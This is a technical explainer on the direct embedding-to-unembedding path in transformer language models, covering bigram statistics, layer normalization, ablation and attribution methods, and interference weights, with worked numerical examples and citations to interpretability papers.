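| Output for one token alone | Run the model on a text of one token | If the token has the same successors at the start of a text as elsewhere, and the model has learned them |
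| Average output | Run the model on every context that ends in the token and average the probabilities | In any model that predicts perfectly |

The last row follows from the rules of probability. Let c stand for everything before the current token a. Averaging the true probability of b over the contexts, weighted by how often each one occurs before a, gives

Σ_c P(c | a) P(b | c, a) = P(b | a).

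Something stronger holds if we imagine that training could set each direct-path entry freely, without disturbing the rest of the model. The slope of the loss for entry (a, b) is then

P(a) × [average Q(b | context) − P(b | a)],

where the average runs over all contexts that end in a. This is the formula for the zero-layer model with an average in place of a single prediction. At the minimum the bracket is zero, so the average output matches the corpus bigram table even if the rest of the model is poor. It also gives a more exact meaning to the remark by Elhage and colleagues that the direct path fills in gaps left by the other terms. A free entry would settle at whatever value makes the average come out right. Actual entries can't all do this, because the matrix has low rank and every change to W_E also affects the layers that read the embedding.

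That value need not be close to the corpus logit, even when the other terms cancel on average. Suppose there are only two tokens, b follows a 80% of the time, and a head adds 2 to the logit of b in half of the contexts that end in a and subtracts 2 in the other half. The corpus log odds are log 4, or 1.39, and the head's contribution averages zero. With a direct-path logit difference of 1.39, though, the model would predict b with probabilities 0.97 and 0.35, an average of only 0.66. The difference has to be 2.45, which gives 0.99 and 0.61, an average of 0.80. (Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities would suggest 0.92, so it matters which one you average.)

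The model's output for one token alone is easier to obtain but harder to interpret. The words that follow "the" at the start of a document may not be typical of those that follow it elsewhere. Every attention head must also put all its weight on that single position. The first position is also unusual. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that residual-stream vectors at the first position in GPT-2 Medium were close to ten times as long as those at other positions. Most of the growth at the first position happened in layer 3, where the length rose from about 500 to 3,600.

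Izzo compared Pythia with corpus counts using one-token inputs. If Pythia treats the first position as oddly as GPT-2 does, that may explain some of the gap Izzo found, and Pythia's average output could be closer to the bigram table than its one-token output is.

### Positions and biases

If a model adds position vectors to the residual stream, the direct term at position i is (e + p_i) W_U, where e is the current token's embedding and p_i is the vector for position i. The next token with the highest score from this term can therefore change with the current token's position.

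In the simplest case, the output is read at only one position, so p_i is always the same vector and can be added to every row of W_E. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, reading only the last position's output. The entries of the resulting direct-path table had an average size of about 2.5 and contributed almost nothing to performance. In the head's table, the entry that copies a number was on average about 22 higher than the entries for other outputs. The task requires comparing numbers across positions, which the direct path cannot do.

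In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the row of W_E W_U for "IN" gives its highest score to "utions". But when the model reads "IN" near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE", the full direct term gives its highest score to "Mrs", so the position vector must have changed the order. Position can also enter through both the direct path and attention, and the two inputs can cancel. For the newline feature, they were almost exactly opposite and added up to a nearly constant amount.

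Biases are simpler, at least in attention-only models. If a head adds a fixed bias to every value vector, the weighted average always includes that bias because the attention weights sum to 1. The bias therefore adds the same vector of scores to the logits at every position. An MLP's output bias and the learned offset in the final layer normalization do the same, aside from any effects through later layers.

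A fixed row of this kind is a natural place for overall token frequencies. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that the bias parameters at the output end of GPT-2 and BERT, another transformer, are related to word frequency. This affects what is left for the direct path, since

log P(b | a) = log P(b) + log [P(b | a) / P(b)].

If the fixed row supplies log P(b), the best zero-layer table holds only the rest of log P(b | a), which is the pointwise mutual information that Levy and Goldberg found in word2vec. W_E W_U plus the fixed row would then match log P(b | a), so comparing W_E W_U alone with log P(b | a) would be a mistake.

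### The final layer normalization

With the fixed steps of the final layer normalization folded into W_U and the fixed row of scores, the direct term becomes

row a of W_E W_U ÷ σ(r),

where r is the final residual stream and σ(r) is the standard deviation of its entries. Earlier tokens affect r, and so the size of the direct term. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a variable reweighting of the paths. At a given position, all the paths share the same factor, so the ratio between the direct term and a head's term is unaffected. Comparisons between positions are less straightforward.

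Some neurons appear to work mainly through this factor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which write largely in directions that W_U maps to almost zero. They add little to any logit directly, but they increase the norm of the residual stream, which raises σ and shrinks every logit difference. For example, if there are only two candidate tokens and one leads by 4 logits, its probability is 0.98. Doubling σ reduces the lead to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The neurons strongly affected how spread out the predictions were but changed the ranking of the tokens little. A neuron like this can therefore weaken the direct path in some contexts without writing directly to the affected logits.

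The variable scale also makes it unclear how much the direct path contributes to a particular prediction. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) notes that the final normalization prevents one from reading directions in the stream directly as changes to the logits. One common approach, direct logit attribution, uses the σ from the actual run and treats it as a constant. Baroni and colleagues compare it with the direct effect of a component c, which removes c from the final stream and recomputes the normalization:

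direct effect = LN(r) W_U − LN(r − c) W_U.

Suppose a component supplies 2 units of a logit of 6. Removing it leaves 4 units, but if the removal also reduces σ by a fifth, the logit becomes 4/0.8 = 5. Direct logit attribution then gives 2, while the direct effect is 1. Chen and colleagues' jet expansion uses a third scale for the direct path because it normalizes the embedding on its own. For a fixed current token, its scores differ from those of direct logit attribution by a single positive factor, leaving aside the learned offset.

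Baroni and colleagues measured the discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, on the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. Direct logit attribution differed from the direct effect by 49% of the effect's average size. They then removed layer normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing σ with a fixed average, one normalization at a time, and briefly training the model after each replacement so that it could adjust. The models still worked after this change. In the resulting version of GPT-2 small, the discrepancy was necessarily zero, because dividing by a constant is a linear operation.

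| Model | Original loss | Further training, normalization kept | Further training, normalization removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

These are losses in nats on held-out web text, and longer training did not close the gap to the models that kept normalization. Removing normalization also made predictions overconfident. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalization. On one broader collection of text, the converted GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 nats because of extreme errors on a few sequences. A variable scale therefore helps control confidence, but GPT-2 retains most of its predictive ability without one.

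In the converted models, the direct term is again a fixed table plus fixed scores for each position, and you can read its effect on the logits exactly. But the extra training can change W_E and W_U, so the table belongs to a slightly different model from the original. Baroni and colleagues also measured attention heads, so the 49% figure does not estimate the error for the embedding.

Knowing the direct effect exactly also doesn't tell us what the embedding does through later layers. Baroni and colleagues tested such indirect effects with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if part of the stream were replaced with its value from another prompt. Its accuracy did not improve when they removed layer normalization, so they suspect that other nonlinear parts of the model cause the errors.

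*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) keeps the frozen scale and adds a useful correction, subtracting the average unembedding vector from each column of W_U to remove the arbitrary constant from every row of logits. It also gives a reason not to treat large contributions as causes. In GPT-2 small, attention heads in the first block received credit whether or not a prompt contained the task under study, and behaved like a bias term. The direct path has a similar problem, since it makes the same contribution up to scale whenever the same token comes last. Measuring how much a model depends on the direct path requires other methods, such as removing paths and recording the loss.

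### From logits to probabilities

As the earlier "Obama" example showed, the effect of a direct-path score depends on the probability p that the token would otherwise have. In general, adding δ to the token's logit changes p to

p e^δ / [1 + p (e^δ − 1)].

When the token does occur, its surprisal falls by δ − log [1 + p (e^δ − 1)]. When some other token occurs instead, that token's surprisal rises by log [1 + p (e^δ − 1)]. The gain and the cost always add up to δ, and p determines how they divide. For δ = 3:

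| Probability before | Probability after | Gain if the token occurs | Cost if another token occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.83 nats | 0.17 nats |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.64 nats | 2.36 nats |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.01 nats | 2.99 nats |

So a high entry in W_E W_U reduces the loss most when the token follows but the rest of the model gives it a low probability. If the token doesn't follow and the rest of the model already gives it a probability near zero, the entry adds almost nothing to the loss. A model can therefore have high entries for continuations that never occur.

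The "ACETYLCHOLINE" example shows how much the other paths can matter. At "IN", the highest-scoring token was "Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. The correct continuation, "E", scored fairly high on all three paths but highest on none, and it came out ahead when the scores were added.

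## How much of the output does the direct path account for?

There are three common ways to measure the direct path's contribution. You can run the model with only the direct path and record the loss, remove only the direct path and measure how much the loss rises, or take one logit and calculate the fraction that comes from the embedding. For the same model, one measure can show that the path helps while another shows that it doesn't.

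Write e for the current token's embedding and s for everything the layers add to it, so that the final residual stream is e + s. Let L(x) be the average loss when the unembedding receives x. Then

loss with only the direct path = L(e),

cost of removing the direct path = L(s) − L(e + s),

share of token b's logit = (e · u_b) / ((e + s) · u_b).

In the second formula, the layers still read the embedding as usual. Only the final sum lacks it.

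### Why the order matters

Suppose a model has only a direct path and attention heads. Its loss is 9.0 nats with the direct path alone, 5.0 with the heads alone, and 3.8 with both (these figures are invented). Assigning equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8 nats.

| Order | Reduction from the direct path | Reduction from the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path first | 1.8 nats | 5.2 nats |
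| Heads first | 1.2 nats | 5.8 nats |

The total is 7.0 nats in either order. The direct path reduces the loss by 0.6 nats more when it is added first, because the heads can also predict some of what it predicts, such as how common commas are. Averaging the two orders gives 1.5 nats, which game theorists call the Shapley value. The average is a fair way to divide the total, but it isn't the change in loss from any single experiment.

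Two parts can also be worth more together than separately. In the earlier three-word example, one model had a direct path with the ideal table's signs reversed, and a head that corrected it. Its losses are:

| Parts in use | Loss |
|---|---|
| None (even guessing) | 1.099 nats |
| Direct path only | 1.548 nats |
| Head only | 1.037 nats |
| Both | 0.943 nats |

The direct path raises the loss by 0.45 nats when it is added first. It lowers the loss by 0.09 nats when it is added last, because the logits from the head alone are too large and the direct path reduces them to the right size. After every word, the head contributes 200% of the logit of "very" and the direct path contributes −100%.

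The loss with only the direct path also depends on which scale the final layer normalization uses. If the residual stream's standard deviation grows tenfold between the embedding and the last layer, reusing the scale from the full run makes the differences between direct-path logits a tenth as large as they would be if the embedding were normalized by its own standard deviation. A poor loss may therefore come from the scale rather than from a wrong ranking of tokens.

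### Removing only the direct path

To isolate the direct path, the experimenter has to change the embedding only in the final sum, because deleting it at the start of the model would also remove it from the input to every layer. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) formalizes this kind of intervention, which replaces the value carried along one path with its value on a different input. For the direct path, that means using another token's embedding in the final sum while the layers still read the correct one. The paper defines localization as finding which parts of a network matter for a behavior, whatever those parts compute, so even a large effect would not show that W_E W_U contains sensible bigrams.

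The size of the effect depends on what replaces the direct path's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. For example, suppose there are two candidate tokens, b and c, and the logit of c is always 0. The direct path adds 2 to the logit of b after half of the current tokens and 4 after the other half, while the layers always subtract 3. The logit of b is then −1 or 1, which gives b a probability of 0.27 or 0.73. Suppose also that these match the true probabilities.

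| What replaces the direct path's contribution | Loss | Apparent value of the direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the intact model) | 0.58 nats | |
| Zero | 1.55 nats | 0.97 nats |
| The contribution of a random token | 0.81 nats | 0.23 nats |
| The best constant, which is 3 | 0.69 nats | 0.11 nats |

Most of the damage from using zero comes from losing an average offset of 3, which a bias could supply just as well. The 0.11 nats figure is a better measure of how much the direct path's information about the current token contributes.

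Part of this ranking holds for any direct path, provided the normalization scale stays fixed. The best constant can't do worse than zero or the average contribution, since both are constants. Random replacements can't, on average, do better than the average contribution, because surprisal is a convex function of the logits.

When researchers ablate an attention head, later layers often make up for part of its contribution, so the rise in loss understates what the head normally does. Removing the direct path's term from the final sum avoids this problem because no layers come after that sum, although the final normalization can still change.

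Training a model without a direct path would be a different experiment, since the other layers could learn the same predictions. Bengio and colleagues trained networks with and without direct connections, and both reached similar perplexities.

### The share of one logit

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues give each component credit for a target logit, using the frozen scale and centered unembedding vectors mentioned earlier. The direct path's credit for token b is

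e · (u_b − ū) / σ,

where ū is the average unembedding vector and the learned weights of the final normalization are folded into W_U. Apart from any fixed offsets, the credits of all components add up to the centered logit.

Contributions to a logit can be negative, so percentages are unreliable. If the embedding contributes 5 and everything else contributes −4, the logit is 1 and the embedding's share is 500%.

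The paper also traces credit backward, reassigning the credit of each head or MLP to the components it read from, until all the credit is assigned to the input tokens. The current token's credit therefore covers every route from its embedding to the output, and can be much larger than the credit for the direct path.

To find out which credits matter for a task, Chen and colleagues compared prompts that contained the task with matched prompts that didn't. The task was to complete a sentence with the one name that had appeared only once. Without the task, components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 small were among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often. This kind of comparison can detect the direct path only if the last token differs between the prompts.

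### A measurement on a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues measured the value of the direct path in a two-layer model with attention but no MLPs. Most of the paper's models have twelve heads per layer. With two such layers, the logits are the sum of one direct term, 24 terms for single heads and 144 terms for pairs in which a second-layer head passes on the output of a first-layer head.

The pair terms exist only in the expanded formula, so there is no stored value to set to zero. The paper's "term importance analysis" gets around this by running the model several times:

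1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with these patterns. Save the output of each head, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The unembedding then receives only the embedding, and the loss is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2 and saving the new ones. This gives the loss of the direct path plus single heads.
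4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3. These include the pair terms, so a two-layer model is now complete.

Suppose the model has width one, a single position with embedding 1, a first-layer head that multiplies by 2 and a second-layer head that multiplies by 3. In step 2, the stream stays at 1 and the saved outputs are 2 and 3. In step 3, the stream ends at 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but the second-layer head receives 1 + 2 = 3, so its new output is 9. In step 4, the stream ends at 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, as in the normal run. The increase from 6 to 12 is the pair term, 2 × 3.

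Before the paper was published, co-author Chris Olah described its results in the Stanford CS25 lecture *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*. He said single heads were "by far the most important thing" and the bigram term was "still pretty useful". Together, the pair terms lowered the loss by only 0.3 nats beyond the other terms, or about 0.002 nats per pair if there were 144 pairs. Second-layer heads contributed much more than first-layer heads. The paper concludes that anyone trying to understand such a model should study the direct path and the single heads before the pairs.

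The procedure always adds the direct path first, so it credits that path with any predictions that both it and the heads could make. The pair terms come last and get credit only for what remains. If the terms overlap, as in the invented 10.8-nat example, measuring the direct path last would make its contribution look smaller.

Freezing the attention patterns also affects which heads get credit. Some second-layer heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They rely on a first-layer head that copies information about the previous token into each position. That information shapes the second-layer attention pattern, which every run preserves, so the second-layer head gets the credit. Elhage and colleagues stress that the small pair terms don't measure this kind of interaction. They later found a bug in their diagram of how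 strongly the heads interact, and the corrected version showed more interaction. The bug did not affect the ablation results.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because they describe a toy model from 2021 without MLP layers, which is where *Bigram Subnetworks* mainly found the bigram parameters. The full procedure doesn't work on models with MLPs, because an MLP's output is not a sum over paths. Step 2 still works, since you can replace every layer's output with zeros regardless of what the layer computes.

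### Evidence from ordinary models

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see what the model would predict at that point. At the embedding, before any layer has run, it shows the direct path alone (plus a position vector in models that use one).

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable. In one example, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21 of 32. This suggests that the direct path alone predicts poorly in that model, at least on that passage. Removing the path could still make the model's predictions worse, because later layers may rely on its contribution, as the head in the three-word example did.

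The tuned lens is the paper's remedy. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and an offset k that make the prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. At the embedding, its logits are

(eA + k) W_U = e A W_U + k W_U.

The direct path is the special case in which A is the identity matrix and k is zero. The best lens of this form therefore matches the final output at least as well as the direct path does, but any improvement may come entirely from A and k. For a model of width 768, A and k together contain 590,592 adjustable numbers. The offset k alone can supply overall token frequencies. In the three-word example, setting A to −1 turns the reversed table into the ideal one and lowers the loss from 1.548 to 0.943 nats, although W_E W_U has not changed.

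Leaving position aside, a lens at the embedding receives only the current token, so its loss on text cannot fall below the bigram entropy, which is also the floor for a zero-layer model. Its closest possible match to the final predictions is their average over all contexts that end in that token. A tuned lens at layer zero therefore measures how much of the output a linear map from the current token's embedding can reproduce. The direct path can reproduce no more than this and may reproduce far less. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* reports a different prediction map that outperforms earlier methods, but at the embedding it would also be limited to information about the current token.

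Another approach is to compare the model's predictions with counts from its training text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) does this using sets of rules built from counts of short token sequences. The model's most likely next token matched the rules' choice in 79% of cases on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. Nguyen picked the rule closest to the model's prediction for each context, so these figures measure how often some simple statistic describes the model's first choice. Most of the rules use more than the current token, and a bigram rule alone would presumably agree less often. Even perfect agreement with a bigram rule would not show whether the prediction came from W_E W_U or an MLP.

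The drop in a model's loss from the first token of a text to the second gives a rough estimate of how much knowing the current token helps prediction, through the direct path or any other. As Olah pointed out in the lecture, the loss should be close to the unigram entropy on the first token and close to the bigram entropy on the second. If the texts start at random points in documents, the loss on the second token can't be lower on average than the bigram entropy. The estimate is only as good as the model's predictions from a single token, and Izzo found that these don't match the corpus very closely.

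A more recent experiment measured how much models depend on the embedding's other routes. Chen and colleagues ran Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters on text from the Pile, a large public collection. They subtracted the output of one component, such as the embedding, from what either all later attention layers or all later MLPs read, and recorded the change in perplexity. The effects in the largest model spanned four to five orders of magnitude, and the paper's scores predicted their ranking within each layer well (rank correlations of 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs). But the embedding is the only component at its level, so a ranking within layers can't test its score. The experiment also left the direct path in place and did not measure the effect of removing that path.

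No one appears to have published the loss of a large current model with only its direct path. It would be cheap to compute. Let z(a, b) be the direct path's logit for b after a, including the final normalization. If the model adds no position vectors to the stream, then

L(e) = Σ_a P(a) Σ_b P(b | a) [log Σ_c exp z(a, c) − z(a, b)].

Computing the direct path's cross-entropy on corpus bigrams requires only the weights and a bigram table, without running the layers. For a model with GPT-2 small's vocabulary and width, computing every logit takes about 1.9 trillion multiplications, or a few seconds on a modern graphics processor. Subtracting the bigram entropy from the cross-entropy would also give the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corpus bigram table and the direct path's predictions. Measuring how removing the path changes the loss would require running the full model, but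 the only significant extra computation would be a second multiplication by W_U at each position.

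## Can single entries of the matrix be read as facts the model has learned?

The loss describes the direct path as a whole, but W_E W_U is most convenient for looking up single entries, such as the score of "Obama" after "Barack". Apart from any normalization, each entry is the amount that the direct path adds to a logit, but it is less clear that it also reflects something the model learned from its training text. In the one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the highest entry in the row for "IN" belongs to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the model's training text.

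The model has a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no layer normalization and no biases, so an entry of W_E W_U adds exactly the same amount to a logit in every context. It was trained on about 98 million tokens of English and code, each used once. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, so some of the odd entries in W_E W_U might have shrunk with more training.

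### Why unintended entries appear

The model's two embedding matrices hold 2 × 4,096 × 256 numbers, or about 2.1 million. Their product has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. That is eight entries for every stored number, so training can't set each entry independently.

By a rough calculation, the side effects can be as large as the intended effects. Suppose each token's column of W_U is a random vector of length 1 in 256 dimensions, and the embedding of "IN" is the sum of the columns for 20 tokens that should follow it. Each of these 20 tokens then scores about 1. Every other token's score is the sum of 20 chance overlaps (dot products). Each overlap is typically about 1/√256, or 1/16, in size, so the sum is typically about √20/16 = 0.28. But there are over 4,000 other tokens, and the largest of 4,000 normally distributed numbers is usually about 3.6 standard deviations above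 the mean. The highest-scoring unrelated token therefore scores about 3.6 × 0.28 = 1.0, as much as a typical intended one.

Greater width reduces the problem. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) lists Llama 3 8B as having a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of more than 128,000. With 20 intended successors, the same calculation gives a highest accidental score of about 0.3. The score would return to 1 with about 200 intended successors, which is not many for a common word. Trained vectors aren't random, however, and training can reduce the most damaging overlaps.

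This is a case of superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Here the features are tokens. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that overlap can also help when features are correlated, because a network can arrange them so that interference reinforces the signal. For example, if upper-case word endings have similar columns in W_U, raising the score of one after "IN" also raises the scores of the others, many of which are plausible too.

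Training does little to remove an accidental entry that other parts of the model already override. But if the entry for a pair that never occurs, such as "utions" after "IN", could be adjusted independently, raising it would never reduce the loss, so training would never have raised it. The entry is nonetheless the highest in its row, which is good evidence that changes to other entries pushed it there.

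Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the effect in small artificial networks where they knew which weights the task needed. One network connected 128 inputs to 128 outputs through 16 dimensions. Its needed weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. They also trained two copies of a simpler network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random initializations. The needed weights were clearly positive in both copies, whereas the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. One could apply the same check to W_E W_U by training a second model and trusting only entries that are high in both, although this doubles the training compute.

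The note also discusses two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight and the value it would have if the model had no narrow bottleneck. By that definition, an entry of 3.4 whose ideal value is 3 contains 0.4 of interference, even though the entry is useful. The second depends only on how the loss changes when you remove the weight. The 2026 paper uses the second definition, which classifies whole entries and doesn't measure whether a useful one has the right size.

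### Two ways to score an entry

The paper scores each weight on effectiveness, meaning how much the weight changes the model's predictions, and on helpfulness, meaning whether the change improves them.

To get the effectiveness of a weight, let v be the list of amounts that it adds to the logits at some position, and let Var_p(v) be the variance of these amounts when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. Then

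effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(v) over the text.

This approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. An entry w of W_E W_U changes only the logit of b, and only when the current token is a. If p is the probability that the full model gives to b, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² P(a) × average of p(1 − p) after a.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when you remove the weight. For an entry of W_E W_U, it equals

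P(a) × average after a of [log(1 − p(1 − e^−w)) + (w if b comes next, otherwise 0)].

A positive value means the entry lowers the loss, and a negative value means it raises it. The following figures are invented. The scores are averages over occurrences of "IN" and leave out the factor P(a).

| | "utions" after "IN" | "E" after "IN" |
|---|---|---|
| Entry w | 5 | 2 |
| Model's probability p | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
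| How often it really follows | Never | 10% of the time |
| Effectiveness | 0.00001 nats | 0.18 nats |
| Helpfulness | −0.000001 nats | 0.11 nats |

The larger entry hardly matters because its token is never plausible. Effectiveness is an approximation, and for "E" it overstates the exact divergence of 0.11 nats. The exact divergence equals the helpfulness because the model's probability for "E" is correct in this example.

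The two scores are closely related. Expanding the formula for a small entry gives

helpfulness ≈ effectiveness + w P(a) × [P(b | a) − average p after a].

The bracket is zero when the model predicts b after a as often as b occurs there, and then any entry that changes the model's predictions is helpful. An entry can be harmful only if the model's average prediction is off in the direction that the entry pushes it. For instance, a positive entry can be harmful only if the model gives the token too much probability. If training could set an entry freely to its best value, removing it could never lower the loss, because the loss is a convex function of each entry. Harmful entries therefore exist only because training cannot set them freely or has not finished.

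If a pair never occurs, the sign of its entry determines whether the entry helps. The term for b coming next drops out, leaving only the logarithm, which is negative for a positive entry and positive for a negative one. Every positive entry for such a pair is therefore at least slightly harmful. The "helpful" entries include a great many that only push down tokens that would never have followed anyway, and few people would call those facts about language.

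### The row for "IN"

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* estimated effectiveness from about 537 million tokens of text. Sorting the row for "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list than sorting it by the size of the entries.

| How the row is sorted | What comes out on top |
|---|---|
| Size of the entry | "utions" |
| Effectiveness | "T", then "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" |
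| Helpfulness | Largely the same leading tokens as for effectiveness |

The tokens with the highest effectiveness are all pronounceable upper-case continuations of "IN", which makes sense because "IN" mostly occurs in text written in capitals. "T" in fact follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

The effectiveness of "utions" is about a thousandth that of the most effective entries in the row. Its entry is the largest, so the squared weight in the formula can't explain the gap, which must come entirely from p(1 − p). The full model must give "utions" a very low probability whenever the current token is "IN".

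The same is true of the row as a whole. Its entries roughly follow a normal distribution, and the median entry is about a third as large as the largest. Effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, and its median is 10,000 times smaller than its maximum. Squaring a threefold difference in size gives only a factor of nine, so most of the variation in effectiveness comes from how plausible the tokens are. Plausibility depends on attention and the MLP as well as the direct path, so you can't read it from W_E W_U.

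However, effectiveness doesn't cleanly separate helpful entries from harmful ones. As it rises, the entries for "IN" split into a helpful group and a harmful group, and only the helpful group reaches the highest values. A high rank by effectiveness therefore suggests that an entry helps, but a middling rank is little evidence either way.

The factor P(a) also matters when comparing entries from different rows. If one token is a thousand times rarer than another, and the model is equally unsure what follows each, an entry for the rare token has to be about 32 times as large (the square root of 1,000) to be equally effective. Removing the least effective entries from the whole table could therefore easily discard a correct entry for a rare name and keep a mediocre one for a comma. Ranking the entries within a rare token's own row is a better way to find out what the model has learned about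 that token.

### When the largest weights are the useful ones

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to how helpful it is. The paper describes an MLP feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights to the logits favor the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights suppress tokens such as "European" and "fran". The largest weights are also quite helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list.

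A feature that responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages behaves more like "IN". Its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script and are either harmful or ineffective. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

Both examples use weights from MLP features, not entries of W_E W_U, but they show that the largest weights can be more trustworthy in one row than in another, even when both rows come from the same model and are read through the same W_U. The Chinese feature may be easy to interpret because its successors form a small and distinctive group, but the paper doesn't test this.

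### Pruning the whole model

To study more than a few rows, the paper expanded the entire model into direct connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and logits. The 4,096 features come from a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the MLP. The connections fall into six families, and the model's dimensions determine the size of each.

| Family | Weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logit | 21.0 million |
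| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Attended token or position to logit, for each head | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to feature, for each head | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that set the attention scores, for each head | 104.9 million |

That makes about 331 million weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters in the original model. W_E W_U accounts for 16.8 million of these weights, or about 5%. The first family has 21.0 million weights in all, and the rest of them come from positions.

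Weights were removed from all six families, starting with the least effective, to measure the effect on held-out text. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats.

| Weights kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 0.011 nats |
| 15% | 0.070 nats |

Performance was much worse with only 1% of the weights, which is about the number of parameters in the original model. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP exactly, so the expanded model adds back the part it misses. The paper does not score that part.

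We can't tell from these figures how many entries of W_E W_U are dispensable, since 95% of the weights are outside that matrix. Only a few of the paper's results apply to the token-to-logit family on its own. At every density, removing the least effective weights in this family did less damage than removing the smallest ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

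The paper also estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights from all the families, using a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% were helpful and 12.7% had no effect, which leaves about 40% harmful. Many of the weights' average effects are too close to zero to be sure of the sign, because a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

About half the weights counted as helpful, but much of that share could arise by chance. If half the weights for pairs that never occur happen to be negative, half of them will count as helpful. The changes in loss are more informative than the counts. The helpful weights in the sample lowered the loss by a total of 0.000144 nats and the harmful ones raised it by 0.000011, so the benefit was about 13 times the harm. About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the benefit, and 13.6% accounted for 99%.

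Adding up the effects of single weights can mislead, because removing two weights together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. For example, if every entry in a row of W_E W_U equals 1, removing any one of them changes the predictions, but removing all of them changes nothing. Similarly, adding a constant to a row doesn't affect the model's output, but it changes the effectiveness and helpfulness of every entry in that row. Subtracting the average unembedding vector first, as Chen and colleagues do when they assign credit, would at least fix the constant in the same way for every row.

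Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, addressed the problem of joint effects. They rebuilt the toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, but froze the matrix leading into the bottleneck. They then trained a ranking of the weights to keep the loss low however many weights were kept. Removing some of the interference weights lowered the network's loss, so the interference had been harming its performance. Ranking the weights by size, or by how often their inputs and outputs were active together, did much worse than the trained ranking. Nobody appears to have applied the method to W_E W_U in a language model.

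Even with a perfect ranking, you could prune the description of the model but generally not the model itself, because deleting one entry from the expanded table usually leaves a table that no longer factors into a W_E and W_U of width 256. The pruned description is also still large, with tens of millions of weights. The paper suggests that grouping tokens, for instance by language or part of speech, would probably shorten it more than deleting further entries. An alternative is to train models with sparse weights from the start.

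### Reading weights without data

The scores for "IN" depend on hundreds of millions of tokens of text, but much of the appeal of W_E W_U was that you could read it without any text. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) argued for reading weights directly in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, because explanations based on running a model on particular inputs may not hold for other inputs. They multiplied the weights of attention and MLP layers by the embedding matrix to get scores for tokens or pairs of tokens. They kept only the highest scores because a sorted list of 50,000 tokens is too long to read.

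The "IN" row shows the risk in keeping only the highest scores. But Dar and colleagues also had evidence that doesn't depend on single entries. They used the shared vocabulary to transfer a film-review classifier from one trained model to another that had never learned the task. In 30% of cases, the classifier was 70% accurate without further training, where guessing would give 50%. Although a 30% success rate isn't high, thousands of entries taken together can evidently carry information even if some of the largest are accidents.

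Researchers also disagree about what you can read from the weights of a model with one attention layer. Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer model without MLPs as a bigram table plus tables of "skip-trigrams". A skip-trigram raises or lowers the score of token C as the next token when the current token is B and token A appears earlier. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed that you can read bigrams from the embedding and unembedding matrices of a model with no layers, but denied that one-layer models reduce to bigrams and skip-trigrams.

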